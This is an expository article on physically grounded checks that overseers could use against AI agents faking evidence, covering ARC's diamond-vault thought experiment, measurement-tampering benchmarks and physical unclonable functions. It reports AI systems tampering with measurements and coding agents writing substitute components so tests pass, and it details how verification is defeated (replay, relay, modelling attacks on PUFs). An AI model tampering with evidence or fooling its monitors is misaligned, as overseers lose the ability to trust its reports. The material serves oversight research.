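# Physically grounded checks that AI agents cannot cheaply fake

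## Why an overseer would want evidence that is costly to fake

A physically grounded check tests evidence whose reliability depends on physical facts, such as how light falls on a scene, how long a signal takes to cross a distance, or the accidental structure of a manufactured object. Weapons inspectors, insurers and customs officers use such checks because they have to judge events they did not see. So do people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. An agent's overseer mostly sees photographs, sensor readings, log files and status reports. Many of these pass through computers that the agent can write to, and current AI systems can produce convincing images and text with little effort. The overseer therefore wants evidence that an honest agent can supply easily but a dishonest one cannot. The *fabrication cost* of such evidence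 is the computation, time, equipment or access a faker needs to produce a false version that passes the check.

### The diamond in the vault

AI safety researchers often approach the problem through a thought experiment, given in general form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show after any given series of actions. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. The search does not favour actions that make the world good over actions that make the footage good. If altering a camera takes less effort than doing the job, the search will tend to select actions that alter the camera. The model may well contain the information that someone altered the feed, and the hard part is getting that information out, which is the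 problem the report's title refers to.

ARC's November 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault with several cameras and a machine-learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will record over the next hour. The video can still show a diamond after the real one is gone. Someone can alter the feed so that it no longer shows the room, or a robber can swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, in which case the cameras work perfectly but film the fake.

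ARC's remedy is to examine the predictor's internal workings. Normally, the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If the predictor forecasts the same picture for some other reason, an alarm should go off. By that standard, even an atom-for-atom replica would trigger the alarm, since the robber's copying would now be the reason the picture stays the same.

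Nobody has shown that an alarm of this kind is always possible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the doubt with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, you pick a random smaller number *a*, compute *a* to the power *n*, divide by *n*, and check whether the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes for every choice of *a*, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A system that had learned only this test would treat 561 as prime and have no information suggesting otherwise. A predictor of camera footage might likewise fail to distinguish a safe scene from a well-faked one. Better primality tests do exist, and Paul Christiano, who wrote the essay, knew of no case in which every efficient test fails to distinguish two clearly different mechanisms. He still gave only about a 20% chance that a general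 theorem excluding such cases is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Hardening the sensors

If the honest case and the faked case might look alike from inside the model, overseers can instead work on the vault's sensors. In the same essay, Christiano considers hardening them until tampering with them is more difficult than the intended task. The overseers would install many redundant sensors, study the physical principles by which each could fail, and pay people to attack them.

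He sees some advantages in the plan. AI systems could help design the sensors and look for their weak points. The sensors would only have to provide enough evidence to settle a dispute over whether a particular record might be the product of tampering, rather than reliably signal that a disaster is under way. The judge in that dispute could be very strict, counting anything odd against the record. Many of the most alarming schemes also involve building an outside agent to do the tampering, and overseers can watch for this.

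But ARC also gives two reasons to fear the approach. First, it depends on what counts as a "sensor reading". If a reading is whatever number ends up in a file in a data centre, then whoever seizes the data centre has tampered perfectly and can also erase the evidence. Second, the approach results in a world that ARC calls "highly unstable", in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could and only the balance of physical power stops them. ARC also warns that repeatedly improving measurement could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

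These objections apply most strongly to AI systems far more capable than their overseers. An agent that skips a job to save effort is a smaller problem, and it may be enough to make faking the evidence take more effort than doing the work.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader proposed putting a security tag inside the diamond, powered by incoming light and holding a cryptographic secret. A laser shining into the room sends the tag a continuous stream of questions, and a very fast camera records the answers. The exchange is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag holds the secret without revealing it. A forger who controls the camera feed must then also supply correct answers, by extracting the secret, moving the tag into a lookalike stone, or wiring the tag into the fake feed. Any of these would have to be finished between two frames, which at a thousand frames a second leaves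 at most a millisecond. The reader granted that this is not physically impossible, only extremely hard to do in the time.

Christiano thought the idea useful in principle. He found it quite plausible that cryptographic hardware, especially hardware that destroys its own secret when it detects tampering, could protect sensors even against wildly superhuman attackers. He replied that the weak point is the tagging. Cryptography helps a great deal against someone who intercepts signals on the way to the data centre, but it does much less to establish that the tag is still in the diamond. The hardware has to detect an intrusion before it can destroy the secret, and detecting intrusions was already the sensors' job. He also said that he would like a better solution to alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) than one that relies entirely on anything like sensor hardening.

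Curiel, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, made a similar proposal that has the same problem. He suggested chips with trusted timestamps that continuously confirm that nothing has come within 10 cm of the diamond, that the temperature is regular and that the pedestal bears exactly the right weight. Each chip blocks only one method of tampering, so the designer still has to think of the others. Curiel himself suspected that the solution was too specific to the diamond.

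### Measurement tampering as a machine-learning problem

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result instead of achieving it. In the paper's simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program that initially holds an object called Diamond. Lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" then make changes. At the end, print statements report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". In an honest case, all three are positive because the diamond is there. In a fake positive, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and other code has rewritten the functions that report shine and description.

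Each version of this dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples, which are simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. A language model learns to predict the printed output. The task is then to turn that model into a detector of the diamond itself, without showing it the right answers for untrusted examples. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gets 0.5.

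One technique uses tampering that leaves the measurements in conflict. If one measurement indicates that the diamond is present and another that it is absent, something has interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate these cases from the trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that left no contradiction. On the diamond data, this and three other techniques beat simple baselines, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether they came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that deceives its auditors, the same technique did best but was far from perfect. On a fourth dataset, about whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no technique had much success. The researchers planted all the tampering by hand or by prompt, so the results provide little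 evidence about an AI that devises its own.

Later work has improved on parts of this without settling it. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* treats the task as part of the wider effort to train strong models under weaker supervisors, and argues that it is more promising than the general case because tampering has a particular structure to exploit. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of unusual internal activity. Some discriminated well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers think the methods may suit low-stakes uses. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train several classifiers that agree on the known examples but disagree on some of the new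 ones, so that one may track the diamond while another tracks the printouts. A few examples with known answers then show which is which. Their method was competitive on the tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements.

Coding agents have supplied natural examples. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents were given software to install that needed a missing component. In one trial, both agent setups reported success and the tests passed, but only because the agent had written a substitute for the component. Telling agents not to do this reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

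In software, an overseer can check a reported score directly by recomputing it. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this with a trusted copy of the scoring code, then compares the result with the score the agent's run reported. The benchmark also checks whether the agent changed the scoring file or tried to read forbidden data. It does not count a mismatch alone as cheating, since scores can differ for innocent reasons. This approach depends on being able to recompute the truth, which an overseer cannot do for the contents of a distant room.

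### Provers, verifiers and kinds of check

In the standard vocabulary of security, the *prover* makes a claim and supplies the evidence, and the *verifier* tests the evidence and decides whether to accept the claim. Here the prover is often an AI agent, or whoever runs it. If a tenant tells a landlord in another city that the ceiling has stopped leaking, the tenant is the prover and the landlord is the verifier.

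A *passive check* examines evidence that already exists. For example, a landlord might enlarge the tenant's photograph to look for damp patches or signs of editing. In an *active check*, the verifier sends a challenge or adds a signal, then examines the physical response. For example, the landlord might video call the tenant and ask them to press a paper towel against the plaster.

*Freshness* is assurance that the evidence was created after the verifier asked for it. The landlord can get some assurance by choosing an unusual word and asking for a photograph of the stain with that word on a card beside it. Without freshness, the tenant can try *replay*, which means presenting old genuine evidence as new, such as a photograph from before the leak. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025) describes a technical defence in which a system interprets wireless signals and attaches to each result a cryptographic proof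 tied to a particular window of time. When the researchers resubmitted results from earlier windows, the proofs no longer matched, and the verifier rejected all of them in the cases tested.

*Relay* is harder to catch. The prover passes the challenge to a genuine device somewhere else and returns its answer. In the landlord's case, the tenant sends the odd word to a neighbour with an identical, dry ceiling and forwards the neighbour's photograph. The photograph is unedited and a minute old, but it shows the wrong ceiling. A timestamp does not help here, so the landlord would need some evidence of where the photograph was taken.

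### What makes faking hard

Some objects are hard to copy because they contain random physical irregularities, such as the fibres in paper, specks in a piece of glass or tiny variations in a microchip. These form by accident, and even the factory that made the object could not make it again. Physical unclonable functions are objects whose responses depend on such irregularities, which makes them hard to copy. The protection weakens if somebody learns to predict the responses, which may be possible without copying the object.

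Other checks rely on a real system responding faster than a faker can calculate its response, even if the faker has a full description of the system and knows every law that governs it. Such a check needs a deadline, and it works only as long as the faker has no faster computer and cannot do the calculation beforehand.

A secret key can also make evidence hard to fake. A signature on a sensor reading is easy to produce with the right key and practically impossible without it, however fast the forger's computer is. But keys leak, and a thief who copies one may leave the original working, so nobody notices.

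The laser tag in the diamond combines a secret with a deadline, which is stronger than either alone because a thief has to obtain the key or move the tag within a fraction of a second. But it needs both a well-kept secret and an accurate clock, so a designer who counts on physics can end up depending on the people who handled the keys.

### A genuine signal and a true claim

All of these difficulties make signals harder to fake, but the overseer wants to know about the world, and a real signal can accompany a false claim about it. When the robber swaps the diamond between frames, the camera records real light, but the claim that the diamond is in the vault is false. The coding agent's tests really did pass. A courier can take an authentic photograph of a parcel on a doorstep and never deliver it.

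*Sandia report draws lessons learned from 'perfect heists' for national security* describes a study of 23 high-value heists, including the 2003 robbery of the Antwerp Diamond Center vault. Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory that works on nuclear security, did the study to learn how to protect national security assets. R&D World reported that thieves used some form of deception in 21 of the heists and that insiders played a part in most. The methods were often crude, and some thieves disabled infrared sensors with hair spray. A cryptographic signature on the output of a sensor blinded this way would still be valid, even though the output gave a false picture of the room.

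A correct answer to the laser shows, through cryptography, that something holding the secret replied. To conclude that the tagged diamond is in the vault, the overseer must also assume that the reply came from the original tag, that the tag is still inside the diamond, and that the diamond is in the real vault rather than a copy next door. Those assumptions depend on how the tag was attached, who had access to the room, and what else the verifier can observe.

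### Recordings and worlds that answer back

One way to support those further steps is to go and look. The reader who proposed the laser tag also asked, with a smile, whether someone could make surprise inspections of the vault. People who want AI systems to monitor agreements between parties make a more general version of the argument. They think such a monitor should explore, perhaps through robots with cameras and an internet connection, instead of relying on whatever data it receives. Its whole surroundings could still be fabricated, but a fake world that stays consistent while the monitor tests it and compares the results is vastly harder to build than a plausible recording.

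The reasoning does support the claim that a live inspection is harder to fake than a recording. A recording is finite, and the faker can spend months on it and only has to get right what the camera saw. To fake a world that an inspector can probe, the faker has to produce consistent results, on time, for tests they haven't seen in advance. Nobody in the exchange quantified the difference, and it shrinks as the prover's control grows. If the prover also controls the inspecting robot's camera or motors, the inspection is no better than a recording. A capable system might also find hidden sensors, or guess their locations from the overseer's past habits. In the extreme case that ARC's researchers like to consider, a vast number of tiny hidden machines imitate the result of almost any experiment an inspector performs.

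Another objection is that many of the things parties to an agreement care about depend on interpretation and can't be seen by a camera, such as what they intended or whether a series of actions amounts to compliance or evasion. Advocates of monitoring replied that a capable system can draw inferences from what is visible. They said they mainly hoped monitoring would widen the range of things people can make agreements about.

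## Objects with unclonable responses: physical unclonable functions

The laser tag suggested for the diamond would store its secret in memory. A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses the accidental structure of an object instead. The challenge is a stimulus, such as a beam of light or a string of bits. The challenge and the response that the verifier measures form a *challenge-response pair*. Researchers have proposed more than 40 kinds of PUF. Many use microchips or specially made pieces of material, but a furnished room or the noise of a camera sensor can serve the same purpose.

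### The optical token

In 2002 researchers at the MIT Media Lab made small tokens of clear epoxy with glass spheres scattered through them. Each token measured 10 by 10 by 2.5 mm and contained about a cent's worth of materials. When a laser shines into a token, the light bounces from sphere to sphere. The emerging waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, producing a grainy pattern called speckle. Shifting the spheres by less than a thousandth of a millimetre can change the pattern completely. A camera records the speckle, and software reduces the picture to 2,400 bits.

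The challenge is the position and angle at which the laser enters the token. Moving the token by about 0.06 mm, or turning it by a tenth of a degree, gave an unrelated pattern. From these measurements, the team estimated that one token could give about 24 billion different responses.

The team considered several ways to fake a token. A forger could map the spheres with existing imaging methods, but rebuilding them would take tens of thousands of layers with details finer than a thousandth of a millimetre. The best comparable process in 2002 could make only five layers. A hologram that imitated the token would have to hold about 100 billion patterns, each too faint to see. Simulating a single response would take around 10²⁶ operations, or about three years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of today's largest supercomputers.

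Some of these margins have shrunk. The team estimated that a table of all the responses would take up at least 10¹⁴ bits and considered that infeasible. That is 12.5 terabytes, which now fits on one hard disk, although filling the table at a thousand measurements a second would still take about three years. The token is also linear, meaning that when two beams enter at once, the emerging light waves are the sum of those each beam would produce alone. Someone who measured enough basic beams could therefore in principle calculate the rest. The team acknowledged this and proposed using a nonlinear scattering material.

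They also suggested a use that is close to the overseer's problem. Engineers could embed a treaty-monitoring sensor in scattering material, and an inspector could then check the sensor's identity and integrity along with its reading. To test the effect of tampering, the team drilled a hole about half a millimetre wide and one millimetre deep into a token. This changed 46% of the response bits, almost as many as using a different token.

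### The silicon version

*Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) introduced the term PUF and moved the idea onto microchips. A factory uses the same masks, or stencils, for every chip of a given design, but random variation in manufacturing changes the delays of wires and transistors by 5% or more. The challenge selects routes through a circuit, and the circuit measures how long signals take along them, so the same challenge gets different answers on different chips.

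Gassend and colleagues defined a PUF by two properties. The device must respond quickly, and an attacker who has had it for a while and made any feasible number of measurements must learn almost nothing about its response to a new, randomly chosen challenge. They also wanted even the factory to be unable to make two identical copies, so that users would need to trust the manufacturer less.

A warm chip is slower than a cold one, so a verifier who compared raw timings might reject a genuine chip on a hot day. The researchers therefore compared delays within the same chip, which heat affects in similar ways.

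They then considered how somebody might forge a chip. One way is to manufacture huge numbers of chips and hope that one matches, which would be very expensive. Another is to open the chip and measure its delays, but removing layers and attaching probes alters them. They thought the most plausible attack was to collect responses and build a mathematical model from them, but they expected this to be hard too, because the model would need delays accurate to within about 0.01%.

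### Enrolment and authentication

The verifier enrols the object before the prover receives it. To do this, the verifier picks challenges at random, measures the object's responses, and stores each challenge with its response in a secret database.

To authenticate the object later, the verifier sends one of the stored challenges. The prover applies it to the object and returns the response. The verifier accepts if the number of bits that differ from the stored response is below a threshold. The verifier then deletes the pair, because an eavesdropper could replay the response if the same challenge came up again. When the stored pairs run out, the object may have to go back to the verifier so that new ones can be recorded, which Gassend and colleagues call "recharging".

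The threshold is necessary because physical measurements vary. The usual measure of difference is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings of bits disagree, often expressed as a fraction of their length. Suppose the stored response to challenge A is 1011 0010 0111 0100. A second reading for the same challenge gives 1011 0110 0111 0000, which differs in 2 of 16 positions, a distance of 0.125. The response to challenge B is 0010 1011 0101 1001, which differs from the stored response to A in 8 positions. That is a distance of 0.5, the average for unrelated random strings. The average distance between repeated responses to one challenge measures the object's noise. The average distance between responses to different challenges, or from different objects, measures how well the verifier can tell them apart.

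In this example, the verifier might accept up to 4 wrong bits. But someone who guesses all 16 bits at random gets at most 4 wrong about once in 26 tries, so real systems use longer responses or several challenges.

The Media Lab team measured these distances with 576 responses from four tokens. Different responses disagreed in 50% of their bits on average, while repeated readings of the same response, after ordinary handling of the tokens, disagreed in 25%. The team set the threshold at 41%, or 984 of the 2,400 bits. According to the curves they fitted to the data, this threshold rejects a genuine token about 1% of the time and accepts an unrelated one about 0.3% of the time. Reading a token at several angles reduces both errors. Neighbouring bits tend to vary together, so the 2,400 bits behaved statistically like 233 independent coin tosses.

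### Weak and strong PUFs

A *weak PUF* has one or a few responses and is mainly used to store a key. The best-known type uses ordinary computer memory. Each memory cell contains transistors that should balance exactly, but tiny mismatches make most cells return to their own particular value, 0 or 1, every time the power comes on. The chip derives a cryptographic key from this start-up pattern, so it does not need to store the key while it is off.

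A verifier comparing responses can allow some errors, but a key has to be exactly right. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) gives a rough formula for keys that come from noisy measurements of the body, and the same arithmetic applies to chips. If each bit is independently wrong with probability *p*, a key of *L* bits is correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*L*, which is about 8% for a 256-bit key with a 1% error rate. The chip therefore stores extra information, called helper data, to correct errors, and the designer has to make sure that this data does not reveal the key.

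The physical disorder protects the key only until someone reads the key. *A new Definition and Classification of Physical Unclonable Functions* (Plaga and Merli, 2015) points out that nothing in a memory-based PUF stops someone with full access from reading its contents. The paper distinguishes a physical duplicate, which reproduces the object, from a mathematical duplicate, which only gives the same responses. Once someone has read a weak PUF, any ordinary memory chip can serve as its mathematical duplicate.

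A *strong PUF* answers so many challenges that nobody can record all the responses. For example, a chip that takes 64-bit challenges has about 18 billion billion of them, and recording every response at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years. But the chip produces all these responses with the same few hundred parts, so some responses may make others predictable. Weak PUFs mostly avoid this problem because manufacturing variation affects each memory cell separately. An international standard now calls weak PUFs "confined" and strong PUFs "extensive". Other designs abandon secrecy and let anyone simulate the object, but rely on the simulation being slow.

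### Why the arbiter PUF is learnable

The standard example of a strong PUF is the *arbiter PUF*, in which two electrical signals race through a chain of stages, usually 64 or 128. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the two paths run parallel or cross over. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrives first.

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, set out the usual model. Write the challenge as *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, where each *c* is +1 for parallel paths and −1 for crossed ones. Let *w*ᵢ be the difference in delay between the two paths at stage *i*, which is fixed by accident at the factory. Each crossing swaps the signals, so a lead gained at one stage can turn into a deficit later. To keep track of this, let *x*ᵢ be the product of all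 the challenge bits from stage *i* to the end. It is +1 if the number of crossings over that stretch is even and −1 if it is odd. The response is then

*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ).

Anyone who sees the challenge can calculate every *x*, so the only unknowns are the *n* delay differences, which never change. The formula is linear except for the final step of taking the sign, so predicting responses is an old machine learning problem, that of finding the weights of a sum from examples of its sign. Each known challenge-response pair rules out some combinations of weights, and after enough pairs, almost all the remaining combinations give the same predictions.

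A chip with three stages illustrates the leak. Suppose an attacker has seen the response +1 for three challenges whose *x* values are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1), and wants to predict the response for (+1, −1, −1). The sum for this new challenge equals the second sum plus the third minus the first, so an attacker who knew the three sums could calculate it exactly. The attacker sees only their signs, but Fei and colleagues calculate that +1 is still the right guess a little over 70% of the time.

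Gassend and colleagues had already noted that if the delays along a route simply add up, an attacker could set up and solve a system of linear equations. But they argued that real delays do not add exactly and that a well-chosen circuit would have several routes active at once. In the arbiter circuit, however, the delays are close enough to additive for a model to work.

### How many pairs an attack needs

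In 2010, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues turned this weakness into a general attack in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*. They used a set of challenge-response pairs to build programs that gave the same answers as the original device to almost all challenges. Such a program is easy to copy, unlike the device. The attack worked on arbiter PUFs of any size, and also on PUFs that compare the frequencies of small oscillating circuits. *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, a follow-up by Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, covered data from real chips as well as simulations. "Unclonable" is therefore best read as the designer's aim. Plaga and Merli define PUFs this way, so a device that has been broken still counts as a PUF.

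Designers responded by making the formula less linear. An *XOR PUF* sends the same challenge to several arbiter chains and combines their outputs into one bit, which hides the result of each race. A *feed-forward PUF* uses the result of a race partway along the chain to set a later stage. Fei and colleagues compiled the number of challenge-response pairs that two earlier attack studies needed to predict more than 90% of new responses. Some members of Fei's group had carried out one of those studies. The other study used neural networks.

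| Design | Pairs needed, study by Fei's group | Pairs needed, neural-network study |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| XOR of 2 chains | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| XOR of 4 chains | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| XOR of 6 chains | 800,000 | 2 million |
| XOR of 7 chains | 2.4 million | 20 million |
| Feed-forward, 1 loop | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Feed-forward, 2 loops | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Feed-forward, 3 loops | 120,000 | 20,000 |

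These figures are the lowest that particular attacks achieved, and a better attack could need fewer. In the last row, one study needed six times as many pairs as the other, which shows how much the method can matter. Still, the increase along the XOR rows offers real protection if the verifier can limit access. A chip that answers a thousand challenges a second yields 2,000 pairs in two seconds and 20 million in about five and a half hours.

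Limiting access is harder when the prover under suspicion also holds the chip. Gassend and colleagues suggested a *controlled PUF*, which users can reach only through a built-in algorithm that restricts the challenges and the information that leaves the chip. Attempts to bypass the algorithm should destroy the PUF. Security then depends partly on the circuit that runs the algorithm, and the researchers were still looking for ways to protect that circuit.

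Noise can also help an attacker. If a chip gives different answers to the same challenge on different occasions, the two signals racing through it probably arrived at nearly the same time, so the attacker learns more about the delays than a single answer would reveal. Attacks that use this information can make an XOR PUF much easier to learn. In 2015 a team at Ruhr University Bochum used equipment costing about $25 to clone PUF-based cards that were in a wallet in the owner's back pocket.

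Fei and colleagues also tried to measure the leak without training an attack. They simulated more than a million chips, grouped those that gave identical answers to some known challenges, and checked how often the chips in each group agreed on new ones. Even one known challenge-response pair made the other responses of a 64-stage arbiter PUF measurably less random, and adding stages beyond about 32 brought little further improvement. They found a similar bias in the configurable tristate PUF, which has no published successful attack, and concluded that it was not secure. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the simulation shows that one answer carries some information about others but not that anyone could gather and use enough of it to impersonate the chip.

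### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Researchers often support a new design by reporting that machine-learning models predicted its responses no better than chance. Fei and colleagues explain that this can mislead because attacks on these circuits usually either fail, with an accuracy of 50% to 60%, or succeed, with an accuracy above 90%. Accuracy stays near 50% when the model is trained on too few challenge-response pairs, then jumps once there are enough. A model trained on 50,000 pairs would probably do no better than chance against an XOR PUF with seven chains, even though 20 million pairs are enough to break it.

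*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (Acharya, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests a circuit of resistors and capacitors that takes 32-bit challenges and gives 32-bit responses. The researchers collected 80,000 challenge-response pairs for each configuration and used 70% of them for training. Five kinds of model memorised the training data perfectly but got only 50% to 53% of the bits right on new challenges. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the circuit resists machine-learning attacks.

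The test is weak evidence that the circuit resists modelling attacks. The training set had 56,000 challenge-response pairs, while the successful attacks on a six-chain XOR PUF needed at least 800,000, so a design that has already been broken might well have passed the same test. The models were also general-purpose. Attacks on arbiter PUFs first convert the challenge into the *x* values, which makes the problem much easier, and nobody tried a comparable model of this circuit. Finally, about 55% of the response bits were ones, so always guessing 1 would have been more accurate than any of the five models, which suggests that the attacks were weak.

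The same paper compares the new circuit with older designs, listing test accuracies of over 90% for arbiter PUFs and 70% to 85% for XOR PUFs. It does not give the number of pairs each attack used, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a strong circuit or a small dataset.

Whether a model is accurate enough to pass also depends on how many errors the verifier tolerates. The Media Lab's rule accepts a response with up to 41% of its bits wrong, so a model that got 60% of the bits right could pass. A stricter rule would reject that model, but it would work only if the genuine object's responses were more consistent.

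Passing statistical tests of randomness does not show that a PUF's responses are unpredictable either. Karimian, again writing about keys from body measurements, warns that an average distance near 0.5 does not prove that an attacker cannot predict the key. Fei and colleagues give examples of PUFs that looked good when new but were later broken. Researchers proposed the interpose PUF, another combination of arbiter chains, in 2018, and others broke it in 2020. A feed-forward design from 2020 remained unbroken until 2024.

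### Hands-on and hands-off authentication

Whether known responses matter depends partly on who controls the measurement. In *hands-on* authentication, the verifier holds the object and uses a trusted reader, so a forger would need a physical object that looks right and scatters light correctly. The verifier would notice a computer and screen in its place, even if they produced the right pattern.

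In *hands-off* authentication, the object stays with the prover and the verifier sees only its responses. A prover who knows the responses can measure the incoming challenge, look up the correct response and send it back without using the object. Keeping the verifier's database secret does not prevent this if the prover has had the object long enough to tabulate or model its responses. An overseer who gives a PUF to an AI agent's operator faces this problem. One solution is to put a tamper-resistant reader next to the object, but the overseer then has to trust the reader.

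*Quantum readout* is the published defence against this kind of emulation. The verifier's challenge is a single photon, or a very weak pulse of light, in a randomly chosen quantum state. The object scatters the light and returns it. The verifier knows from enrolment what state should come back and measures the returned light to check for it. The responses can be public because the prover no longer knows which challenge to look up. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it destroys most of the information in it.

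Suppose the challenge has *K* independent components and contains *n* photons. An attacker who tries to work out the challenge by measuring it has at most a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *K*) chance of passing one round. With one photon and *K* = 100, this limit is about 2% for one round and about three in a billion for five independent rounds. With 100 photons, the limit for one round rises to just over 50%, because the attacker has more light to measure.

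Laboratory experiments have demonstrated quantum readout of optical PUFs, but the need to send quantum states limits its range to under about 10 km. The method assumes that the attacker cannot physically copy the object or build an optical device that transforms light the same way. The security proofs also assume tamper-resistant equipment, which is difficult to guarantee at a remote site.

Julià Farré, Galetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Secure authentication via Quantum Physical Unclonable Functions*, consider quantum readout more practical than a fully quantum PUF, but less secure against an attacker with quantum equipment. Existing readout schemes use systems of a fixed size, and an attacker could learn how these behave unless further restrictions are imposed. Fully quantum versions generally need memories that can store quantum states for a long time and exchange them with other devices,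 which nobody has yet built. The best candidates for portable storage keep simple states for 4 to 100 hours but have no working connection to photons. The review concludes that practical and robust authentication of this kind remains an open problem.

A relay attack also remains possible in principle, since a prover could forward the photon unmeasured to the genuine object in another building and return the light that comes back.

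## Systems that anyone can simulate, but only slowly

An ordinary PUF loses its value once the prover can predict its responses. Rührmair (2009), in *SIMPL Systems*, proposed an object whose responses anyone can predict, but predicting them takes noticeably longer than measuring them. SIMPL stands for "simulation possible, but laborious". The maker publishes a numerical description of the object and a program that calculates its response to any challenge, but only the holder of the object can get the response quickly, by measuring it. Beckmann and Potkonjak independently described a very similar device, which they called a *public PUF*, at about the same time.

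The idea assumes that nobody can copy the object, even with full knowledge of its structure, and that nothing else can produce its responses as fast. The second assumption must hold for physical machines as well as computer programs, because a faker might build a *functional clone*, a machine with a different structure that is easier to manufacture precisely but gives the same responses just as quickly.

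### Answering before a deadline

To identify the object, the verifier picks a challenge at random, sends it to the prover and starts a clock. The prover applies the challenge to the object and returns the response. If the response arrives after the deadline, the verifier counts it as wrong. Otherwise the verifier runs the slow simulation, which has no deadline, and checks that the results agree. If a response is only one bit long, a faker can guess it half the time, so the verifier repeats the exchange. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of guessing every bit to about one in a million.

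The protocol works only if the deadline *T* satisfies

*t*(measurement) + *t*(communication) ≤ *T* < *t*(simulation).

The left side is the longest time an honest prover might need. The right side is the time taken by the fastest simulation or imitation that anyone could feasibly run. It leaves out the faker's communication time, because the faker may have a much better connection. There must also be too many possible challenges for anyone to calculate most of the answers in advance.

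Suppose an object responds in 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the fastest simulator takes 20, and a message takes up to 50 milliseconds to reach the prover and come back. Rührmair, in *SIMPL Systems as a Keyless Cryptographic and Security Primitive*, uses the first two figures to show why a single response is not enough. The 10-nanosecond difference is too small to detect when the network delay can be five million times as long.

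His solution is a feedback loop, in which each response determines the next challenge. Nobody can begin a step before finishing the one before it, so the times add up. After 100 million steps, the object has taken 1 second and the simulator 2. An answer from the real object arrives within 1.05 seconds, so the verifier could set a deadline of 1.2 seconds and reject the simulator. If the verifier's own computer needs a microsecond per step, checking the answer afterward takes 100 seconds.

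The loop increases the difference between the two times but leaves their ratio at 2. A simulator that takes 11 nanoseconds per step would finish in 1.1 seconds and pass. The verifier could then make the loop ten times longer and set the deadline between 10.05 seconds, the most an honest answer would take, and the 11 seconds the simulator would need. Lengthening the loop stops working once a simulator is as fast as the object.

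### Nothing to extract

Unlike an ordinary PUF, a SIMPL system needs no secret list of recorded responses, because the verifier can calculate the answer to a new challenge at any time. Anyone can act as the verifier.

The object contains no secret, unlike an arbiter PUF, whose internal delays must stay hidden. Rührmair's definition lets an attacker know everything about the object's interior and handle it for a limited time. The attacker then receives a random challenge and must give the correct response before the deadline. The object meets the definition if the attacker's chance of success stays below a chosen limit.

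The definition also gives the attacker any extra string of bits up to a certain length. This excludes devices that only look like SIMPL systems. For example, a chip could append a short random number to each challenge and sign the result with a secret key. To check the signature, a verifier would have to try every possible random number, so checking would be slower than answering. But the attacker's extra string could be the key, which would let the attacker answer as fast as the chip.

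One possible use is a product label that works offline. The label consists of the object, its description and the issuer's digital signature on that description. The device that tests the label needs no secrets, so a thief who takes it apart gains nothing. The issuer still has to protect the signing key, since anyone who stole it could sign a description of a different object.

The same object can authenticate a message, such as a sensor report. The prover sends the message, and the verifier replies with challenges. The prover measures the object's responses, derives a temporary key from them and uses it to calculate a short code that depends on the message. The code has to arrive before a deadline. Anyone can work out the key later, but a code made with it then would miss the deadline. A correct code that arrives on time shows that the message came from somebody with access to the object,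 but the message could still be false. The protocol also doesn't show where the object is, because a prover could relay the challenges to it if the deadline leaves enough time.

### Proposed devices

Such an object has to be complicated enough to be slow to simulate, but simple enough for its maker to describe and stable enough to give the same response every time. A verifier with a modest computer must be able to finish the simulation eventually, but an attacker with many powerful machines must not be able to finish it by the deadline.

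A later paper by Rührmair, also titled *SIMPL Systems*, describes an optical version. An array of small lasers shines into a block of material that scatters light at random, and sensors on the far side record the brightness. The challenge determines which lasers are on. Let *b*ᵢ be 1 if laser *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be that laser's contribution to the light wave at sensor *j*, which depends on the scattering. The brightness at sensor *j* is then

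*I*ⱼ = (*b*₁*a*₁ⱼ + *b*₂*a*₂ⱼ + … + *b*ₖ*a*ₖⱼ)².

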